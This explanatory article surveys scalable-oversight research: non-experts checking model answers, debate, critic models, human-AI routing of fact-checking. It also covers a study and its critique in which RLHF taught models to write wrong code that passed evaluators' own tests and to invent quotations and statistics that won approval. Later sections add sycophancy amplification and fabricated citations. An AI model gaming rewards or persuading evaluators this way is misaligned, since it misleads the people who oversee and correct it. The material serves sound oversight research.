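Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each marked as high, medium or low priority. For the Lojban sentence, the first two questions suggested looking up *klaku* and *krixa*. Recchia and colleagues had registered their main predictions in advance and expected this guidance to help.

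The guidance didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had it got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 on every question and did no research would have scored 75%. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the guidance, at 72% against 74%. For the other 39, the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The disadvantage disappeared, but participants still scored only 75% with the guidance and 74% without it.

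Here too, overall accuracy can hide how much signal the verdicts carry. Suppose one person accepts 98% of the model's answers whether they are right or wrong. She scores 74% and gives no useful signal. Another accepts 90% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. He also scores 74%, but his verdicts weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. He does no better than deference because GPT-4 gives three right answers for every wrong one, so he would have to be three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to match the score from accepting every answer. For a model that is right 95% of the time, he would have to be 19 times as likely. Someone who fails to beat deference can therefore still contribute to training.

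### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after researching it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, including among participants who earned a bonus for being right.

Their explanations suggest why. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and concluded that it had to be correct. Another could not work out a legal question and leaned towards the model's answer because the model was usually right. A third used the guidance to look up a series of points, saw that they agreed with the model, and took this as support for its conclusion.

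Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. *Automation bias*, a narrower term, is the tendency to assume a machine is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two would look much the same in this experiment, because people believed the machine was probably correct.

Some rise in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer should become 82% sure if they find no contradiction and 43% sure if they find one. On wrong answers, drops are less frequent than rises but much larger, so average confidence should fall. (It falls by about 0.3 in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, which is the scale used in the study.) If average confidence in wrong answers rises instead,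 people are probably overestimating how reliable their searches are, unless they were too hesitant about the model's answers to begin with.

Misreading the evidence could have the same effect as confirmation bias. A person who doesn't know the rules on hearsay may find the right web page and think it supports the wrong answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how people judge the same questions when they research them without seeing GPT-4's answer.

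Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked with web searches but no help from a model. These ten averaged 73%, the same as the other participants. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

Even so, a score of 73% reached independently could be far more useful for supervision than 74% reached after seeing the model's answer. If these people's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have agreed with it on 73% of the questions it got right and 27% of those it got wrong. When they agreed, the answer would have been right 89% of the time, and when they disagreed, each would have been right about half the time. A developer could then send the disagreements to a specialist. In practice, people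 and models probably find some of the same questions difficult, which would make their agreement less informative. But asking evaluators to answer first takes little extra effort. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI did worse if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves.

### The signal that survived

Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, but their confidence rose more when its answers were right. The difference was 0.72 in log odds, which roughly doubles the odds. For example, a participant who ended up 70% sure of a typical wrong answer would have been about 83% sure of a comparable right one. The preliminary experiment produced a similar difference.

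A simple vote would discard this difference in confidence. Evaluators who are 70% sure and 83% sure both accept the answer, so if they only click "correct" or "incorrect", the right and wrong answers look alike. If they record how sure they are, a developer could give more weight to the confident approvals, or ask a specialist to review the answers that inspired least confidence. Reviewing those answers would find more mistakes than reviewing the same number at random, but it would miss the wrong answers that evaluators found most convincing.

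It's harder to say how much a large group of evaluators could add. Participants' estimates of the correct answer varied far more from question to question than from person to person (the standard deviations were 0.85 and 0.29 in log odds), presumably in part because GPT-4's wrong answers pulled everyone in the same direction. Adding evaluators would measure more precisely how convincing each answer was to non-experts, but it would not make a convincing wrong answer unconvincing. The experiment also included only 12 wrong answers, so the average difference could be larger or smaller for other mistakes.

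The guidance from GPT-4 made people more suspicious of the model's right answers without making them any better at recognising its wrong ones. People who received it moved less towards the right answers than people who did not, and just as far towards the wrong ones.

The quality of the guidance was probably part of the reason. For each of the 12 wrong answers, Recchia and colleagues asked a specialist which of the six research questions would likely lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Every answer had at least one useful question, but on average only 39% were useful, or 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Surgery had the most useful questions, 10 out of 18, and Lojban had the fewest, 4 out of 18. Some of the useful questions would also have taken a long time to research.

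Participants had been told to pursue any of the six listed questions that seemed useful, but choosing well among them requires some of the knowledge they lacked. Someone who doesn't understand a legal rule may not realise that the fourth question is the one that matters. She may spend her 20 minutes confirming three true but irrelevant claims and come away more confident in the answer. Recchia and colleagues add that the list may have overloaded people, or encouraged them to work through it mechanically instead of thinking about the answer.

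### Beyond exam questions

Recchia and colleagues draw cautious conclusions. Their models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, their evaluators were mostly lay people, and both kinds of help were simple. Confirmation bias might be weaker among experts or with a better method. In both studies, the questions also had a fixed set of options and one agreed answer. Neither study used the verdicts to retrain the model, so the results indicate how much information the verdicts contained but not what a model would learn from them.

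Evaluators with limited knowledge can contribute more when asked an easier question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks beyond any single expert and uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A heart specialist, for instance, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

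Enough of these labels make it possible to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong on 30% of the questions will choose the ruled-out option on about 10% of them, so multiplying that figure by three gives its error rate without anyone having to identify a correct answer. The choice must be random, because if the specialists rule out only absurd options that the model would never choose, the model will look better than it is. The method also needs people who can reliably rule something out, which many of the freelancers could not do even with only two options.

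*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open-ended job. A user wants software but doesn't know enough about development to specify it fully or check the result. A model writes the requirements document, and an expert evaluates how closely it matches what the user had in mind. This task is closer to Cotra's original proposal than an exam with an answer key is. Unlike a non-expert answering a question about surgery or contract law, the user knows something the model has to find out, namely what she wants the software to do. It would be a mistake for her to defer to the model on that, however much it knows about programming, but she may still be unable to tell whether page 30 of the document describes what she asked for.

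## Giving evaluators help from other models

A second model could read page 30 for her and point to the sentence that departs from what she asked for. She would then have one sentence to judge instead of a whole document. The main reply to the judgement gap is that people who cannot judge an output alone may be able to judge it with help from AI.

The help can take different forms. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *critique*, a model lists flaws in an output and a person decides whether they are real. In *targeted assistance*, AI checks the cases where it is reliable, and people handle those where they can add something, with whatever support makes them more accurate.

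### Two models arguing opposite sides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models are each given an answer to defend. They present their arguments and reply to each other for a few rounds, and then the evaluator picks an answer. A model trained to win such debates has an incentive to avoid false claims, because its opponent gains by exposing them, but the scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

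Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using people as stand-ins for future AI that argues well. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debates were about hard questions on science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used, with the choices cut down to one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, while the evaluator saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. On average, the quotations in one round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story. After each round, the evaluator stated how likely each answer was, and either stopped or gave up a few points to hear more.

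The comparison condition was consultancy, with a person as the consultant. Evaluators chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. With right and wrong answers equally common, accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f, so 84% corresponds to a t − f of 0.68 and 74% to 0.48.

Debates and consultancies went wrong for different reasons. In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater would have found. In 52% of the wrongly decided consultancies, the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence from the evaluator, which a better consultant would do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that it was not yet skilled enough at arguing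 or deceiving for an opponent to matter.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models did help. The researchers used the same kind of question but made the models more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the one most likely to convince an evaluator. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers had chosen 21 evaluators from 30 candidates without using an answer key, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

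Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, this time with models as evaluators. More persuasive arguments made the evaluators less accurate when they heard a single consultant, as in the example of the persuasive wrong outputs, but more accurate when they heard two debaters. It was easier to argue well for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with the debaters' skill. This is encouraging for training with debate, since a model in training learns whatever wins approval. But the researchers only selected among arguments that an existing model had written. A model trained for thousands of rounds against the same evaluators might find ways of winning that did not appear in 16 attempts.

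### Missing information or missing skill

The evaluators in these experiments had not read the story. They lacked access to the text more than competence, since every reader who had unlimited time with it had answered the questions used by Khan and colleagues correctly. A debater could give them the missing information by quoting the right sentence. The manager who cannot read Japanese already has the whole contract, and if a debater quoted clause 14 to him, he would still have to decide which of two debaters was telling the truth about what the clause means.

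*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that debate helps much less when everyone has the same information. The experiment on law, medicine and Lojban by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to testing evaluators who lack skill. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate, but they were no more accurate overall than the others.

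Reading both sides did make people more sceptical. They moved towards the model's original answer by 1.07 in log odds on average, compared with 1.60 for those who had not seen the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had first answered wrongly, without a comparable loss in accuracy on the rest. This might be the most useful effect debate could have, because those are the answers that need correcting. But it came from an exploratory analysis, and when Recchia and colleagues ran their planned test for a related effect, they found none. They point to a similar pattern in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak models as evaluators, although debate there also made the evaluators less accurate when the stronger model was right.

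### A model that points out flaws

A critic model lists specific problems in an output, and the evaluator checks them. Suppose a critic tells the manager that clause 14 of the translation has swapped the buyer and the seller. He can check this without learning Japanese by comparing the two company names in the original, character by character. Similarly, if a critic says that a certain input will crash a patch, a programmer can run the patch on that input.

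Critique is appealing because a flaw is often easier to verify than a whole answer. One confirmed error is enough to reject a proof of any length, but approving the proof requires that it contain no errors. If the critic finds none, the evaluator still has to judge how likely it is that the critic missed one. Critique can therefore substantially reduce how often evaluators approve wrong outputs without making them any better at recognising the ones the critic misses.

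Some flaws are also hard to verify. For example, the manager could not check a claim by the critic that a phrase in clause 14 is too informal for a contract. Khan and colleagues mention the usual answer, asking for a critique of the critique. Debate does this by having each side attack the other's objections until, with luck, the dispute narrows to something the evaluator can settle.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT, partly on code in which people had deliberately planted bugs, so that the right criticism was known. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

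CriticGPT also reported flaws that did not exist. A critic that lists more problems catches more real ones but also reports more false ones, so developers have to choose a balance. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. Jain and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the critic outperformed individual people, but the combined team did not outperform the critic.

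How much a critic helps depends on the evaluator's ability to check its criticisms. Suppose, for example, that a critic reports a real flaw in 80% of bad outputs and an invented one in 30% of good outputs. An evaluator who believes every report approves 70% of good outputs (t = 0.7) and 20% of bad ones (f = 0.2), so t − f is 0.5, and all of that signal comes from the critic. If she upholds 90% of the real flaws and dismisses half of the invented ones, t − f rises to 0.57. If she can't tell them apart and dismisses half of both, it falls to 0.25, which is worse than if she had believed every report.

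Most experiments can't show which of these people is giving the verdicts. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that studies usually record whether an evaluator rejected a bad solution, but seldom whether she found the error in it. They compiled five collections of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. Some examples are arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify its errors. An evaluator who accepted such an argument would be marked correct in a normal experiment. But a developer who acted on it would repair the wrong part of the program, and a model rewarded for it would learn to make plausible criticisms whether or not they were accurate.

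### Sending people only the cases where they can help

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues starts from the observation that people who are worse than AI on average can still be better at some of the work. The task was to decide whether single sentences were factually accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the ground truth.

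A fact-checking model, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it to measure confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

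People did better, however, on the 280 sentences (about 15% of the total) for which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. A majority of people judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement over the model alone.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences on which it was weakest. They ran nine versions of the assistance and one condition without assistance, with about 72 people in each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for some of these versions. Jain and colleagues do not report the figure marked "about 45%", but it follows from their other averages.

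| What people saw | Accuracy | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus the model's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

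Only the search results with selected quotations gave a significant improvement overall. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they followed the verdict more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Without help, people's ratings matched 71% of the model's correct verdicts and 38% of its wrong ones, a difference of 33 percentage points. The difference was 43 points with the quotations and about 31 with the full output, so people who saw the full output were slightly worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than people who had no help.

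Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that evaluators who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The quotations left people to reach their own conclusion, and a non-expert could judge them. People may have ignored the opposing cases. These were twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

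In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who had the quotations. By majority vote, these people were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later test of a more experienced group, individual accuracy without help was 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3%.

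Practice therefore improved people's judgement about as much as the best assistance had, and they needed assistance less afterwards. People could learn to close part of the gap, at least for fact-checking, though a few hours of practice would be less likely to do the same for surgery.

### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits people unusually well because they can search the web, as the model does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up led by one of the researchers from the DeepMind study. It tested the same approach on 1,586 questions from eight sources, covering difficult science, long stories, web research and spotting deception in transcripts. More than 420 people took part, none recruited for expertise, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

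On the 952 questions that the researchers kept for testing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them scored 69.3%, a gain over the model alone of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The study was far too small for a gain of that size to be distinguishable from chance.

The model was wrong and a majority of people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The actual routing achieved little of this possible gain, because GPT-5-mini was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was unrelated to whether its answer was correct. This failure is a problem because catching an AI that misleads people is one of the main purposes of supervising it.

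Two kinds of assistance, tested on the questions where the model was least confident, did not change the results much. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, less than one question better than the model's 37.7% alone. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Participants also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

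In the other, the model broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the stories and 10 on web research, but lowered it by 42 on one set of graduate-level science questions. On the deception tasks, none of the final answers were correct. The model's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the transcript was behaving suspiciously.

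### When the helper makes the same mistakes

All these methods assume that the helper can detect errors made by the system being checked. If both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 75% of two-choice questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. If the second model repeats 70% of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on is right only 79% of the time, and the evaluator learns little from consulting the second model. She can't tell how often the models share errors without some answers known to be correct.

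Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots among the weaknesses of AI overseers, but they measured only the overlap between the model's errors and people's. Their averages imply that a majority of people were right on about 60% of the questions the model answered correctly and 29% of those it got wrong, so human evaluators are not fully independent of AI either.

The other experiments offer indirect evidence. In the debates about stories, the debaters had the text in front of them, so an error they shared was unlikely to decide the outcome. The rules of debate also give some protection, because they make one copy of a model attack what the other says even if it would otherwise say the same, but they can't make it find an objection it lacks the knowledge to raise. That limit may also explain why most of GPT-4's research questions about its own wrong answers were unhelpful in the main experiment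 by Recchia and colleagues. The DeepMind fact-checker also came from the same model family as the chatbot it checked, but it performed much better, perhaps because it searched for evidence that neither model had produced.

Even if flaws are easy to verify, that solves only part of this problem. An evaluator can reject an invented flaw if she is able to check it, for example by running a program or looking up a quotation. But when the system and its helper both miss a flaw, she has no criticism to verify. CriticGPT found errors in data that had been rated flawless, which shows that a helper can catch errors people overlooked, but nobody could count the errors that CriticGPT also missed.

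### Does any of this beat deference?

Recchia and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no method that had beaten open consultancy with human evaluators. The debate results, which were already public, don't contradict this because the consultants in those experiments had to defend an assigned answer, whereas in open consultancy they choose which answer to defend.

The DeepMind study, published three months later, is a partial exception. Its combined system scored 91.3%, while accepting the fact-checking model's verdict on every sentence would have scored 87.7%. Including human ratings improved accuracy, but mainly because the researchers let the model decide about 85% of the sentences. When people rated every sentence, even with assistance, they were less accurate than the model. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result,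 which may slightly inflate the combined system's score.

The remark still seems right about helping people judge everything a strong model produces. It is too pessimistic about dividing the work, at least for fact-checking with a model whose confidence is reliable. Across the wider range of tasks in 2026, the advantage of dividing the work over deferring to the model was too small to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues think experts might do better than their lay participants, and signals from inside a model might show when it is confidently wrong, but they tested neither idea.

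## Training a model on approval that does not track correctness

The experiments on non-experts and their AI helpers measured how good people's verdicts were, but not what a model learns from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to score well on an imitation of human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the outputs from after the training, but hardly any more of those were correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later reported what they consider major bugs in the part of the experiment that used questions about stories.

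### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores an output can receive. The first is true correctness, which they determine with an answer key or a full set of tests. The second is the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time. The third is the training reward, an automatic imitation of the human verdict.

Training directly raises only the third score, which comes from an imitation of human judgement. If training exploits a weakness in the imitation that people don't share, they can still reject the result. For example, a summariser trained on an automatic score once produced barely readable text. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the imitation had inherited people's own weaknesses, so that training would also raise human approval.

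The researchers used two tasks, QuALITY and APPS. For QuALITY, the test on long stories, they reduced each question to two answer options, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two training rewards. A *task-specific* reward model learned from human judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate experiments, and a *general* one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing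 the two easiest tests in APPS. This crude rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (the correlations were 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated answers to the story questions. They had access to the story and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired more people for both tasks but dismissed those who cheated, were careless or agreed blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

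### More approval, more mistakes

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

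For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programming evaluators and for more than 70% of the other evaluators. With only ten people, though, the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

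Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, to check whether any training would have this effect. Those models did become more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. When evaluators judged programs, their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. So the flaws in the reward, not just the extra training, probably caused much of the damage.

### How wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests

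The easiest tests for a puzzle typically use small, ordinary inputs. A program can pass those and still fail on a long list or an unusual case. The training reward checked only the two easiest tests, so such a program earned as much reward as a correct one. The evaluators then wrote their own simple tests, which differed from the training tests but were similar enough that the wrong programs often passed them.

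Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried, usually three to five. In one case, an evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and declared it correct with 100% confidence. The program passed only 27% of the APPS tests for that puzzle.

The trained model's code was also harder to read. It used fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one job) and had more complicated branching. In another example, the programs from before and after training were both wrong, but the earlier one passed 58% of the APPS tests and the later one only 33%. The earlier program was laid out clearly enough for an evaluator to see that it left out a case. The later program was so tangled that the evaluator had to rely on three tests, all of which it passed.

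The training also removed mistakes that people know how to look for. One puzzle asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program referred to previous customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators spotted this quickly. The later model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed all five of the evaluator's tests. The error was systematic because the mistakes that remained after training were the ones evaluators were least likely to catch.

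On the story questions, the model was better at defending wrong answers after training. Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from supporting one option to supporting the other. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout. In an argument about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

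Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector based on a model's internal activity could recognise flawed code from the model trained with RLHF. It did little better than guessing, although it had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs when a trigger was present.

### How much information the verdicts still carried

By the formula 1 − H(e), a verdict from the programming evaluators carried about 0.10 bits of information before the model was trained (e = 0.313) and about 0.005 bits afterwards (e = 0.457). About 19 verdicts on the trained model's programs would supply as much information as one verdict did before.

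This calculation assumes that evaluators are equally likely to misjudge good and bad programs, and that half of the programs are good. But nearly all the extra errors were false approvals, and Chandna and colleagues found that only about 35% of the programs were correct before RLHF. If we allow for both facts, the information falls from roughly 0.09 bits to 0.01. Most of it is still lost, but a seventh remains instead of a nineteenth.

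Calculating t − f for the story questions requires no assumption about symmetry, because the model was right about half the time and t − f is therefore about 1 − 2e. With the task-specific reward, t − f fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so further training on these evaluators' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers. With the general reward, it fell from 0.18 to 0.04. Some of the negative value may come from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer was recorded as wrong.

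Time pressure also affected these figures. Three minutes is far too short to read one of the stories, and the evaluators might have done much better with half an hour. The programming task is closer to a judgement gap, since the students could read the whole program and run it. Even so, some would no doubt have found more errors in an hour than in ten minutes.

### What the critique found

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the story experiment, using its published code. Their first run reproduced the original pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the published model answered B to 88.5% of questions.

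They found two likely causes in the code. The first was that the reward model scored the model's argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot.

The second cause was that the model in training received only the beginning of each story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the code cut them to about 480. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of those held back for checking. GPT-4o can be wrong too, but it had answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

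These figures leave very little room for improvement. A model that correctly answered every question it could and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, while the original models scored about 50%, the expected score from guessing between two options. The lack of improvement in correctness is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF would do to a model that had a fair chance of being right.

To test this, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. The original model, Llama 2, could not take in texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked it to reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose along with it. (A training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

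Chandna and colleagues then restored the original faults but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But the newer model, unlike the old one, did not learn to exploit the reward. They did not test whether the new model or the new instructions caused this, but point out that the original result would look fragile in either case.

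This last comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a run counted as exploiting the reward only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points, from 52% to 50%. A model whose accuracy stayed the same while it learned to argue its guesses more convincingly would not have met the definition. Detecting that would have required human evaluators, which this study did not have.

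Chandna and colleagues also found smaller problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off the end of the puzzle description in about a third of cases, and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model might respond by writing denser code, which would help explain why evaluators found it hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model without these limits, but say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

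### The authors' reply

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original research team, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a *model organism*, a system that researchers build with a known problem to study it. They needed flawed supervision to see its effects, but they did not instruct the model to deceive anyone or explicitly reward it for doing so. Because the reward models differed considerably from real evaluators, the team considers the effect on people unintended.

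They argue that the setup is realistic because a reward model that cannot see the story represents a person who has no time to check a long document. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, may not have the money to use long ones. They stand by their claim but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

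Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier debate experiments also lacked the story, but knew which quotations were genuine. The reward model here lacked this information, so it did not penalize the model for inventing quotations. They also complain that the paper did not mention these choices. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but a reader could easily miss this in a paper that says it studies "a standard RLHF pipeline".

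The critics' argument that the story experiment was unusual is the more convincing one. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it. The experiment still shows what can happen when a reward contains no information about correctness, as would be the case with a severe judgement gap. But it cannot show how often that situation arises in ordinary training.

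The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has tried to challenge it. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three combinations of task and reward, stories with the general reward, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Stagnation and learned persuasion

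Training a model on a reward that is no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones can leave the model no better than before, or make it more persuasive without making it more accurate, depending on what else affects the reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a related case, in which a model learns to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They find that whether training increases or decreases this agreement depends on whether agreement tends to go with higher reward in the model's outputs before training. To a first approximation, agreement increases if answers that agree have a higher average reward than those that don't.

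The same reasoning applies to other traits. Suppose a share q of a model's answers contain quotations, and these answers earn Δ more reward on average than the rest. A standard simplified description of RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For weak training, the share of answers with quotations changes by about

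β × q × (1 − q) × Δ

With q = 0.2, Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the share grows by about four percentage points. If correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones, Δ for correctness is zero and the share of correct answers doesn't change. If no other trait gets extra reward, the model doesn't change. If quotations get extra reward whether or not they are genuine, the model learns to quote more, and people who find quotations convincing will approve more of its answers. Accuracy can fall if the rewarded trait is more common among wrong answers.

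A developer might notice if training stagnates, because neither approval nor correctness rises. If the model learns to persuade evaluators instead, approval rises and the training appears to have worked. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch a bad training run by reading a few outputs, but those outputs can mislead them like anyone else.

Persuasion also damages later correction more than stagnation does. It makes evaluators' next judgments less informative, as happened on the programming task within a single round of training, while stagnation leaves their ability to judge the model unchanged.

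Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward for agreement to stop sycophancy from increasing. This requires the developer to know which trait to penalise. Developers can easily name flattery or agreement, but it is much harder to name whatever makes a wrong program look right to the person reviewing it.

### Fabricated citations in released models

In a later experiment, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for a similar effect in existing open models. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to versions of several models from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before this training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the assistant versions, but not in most of the earlier versions.

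Naboulsi also built an automatic evaluator that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A person who rewarded answers for citing sources without checking those sources would presumably make the same mistake.

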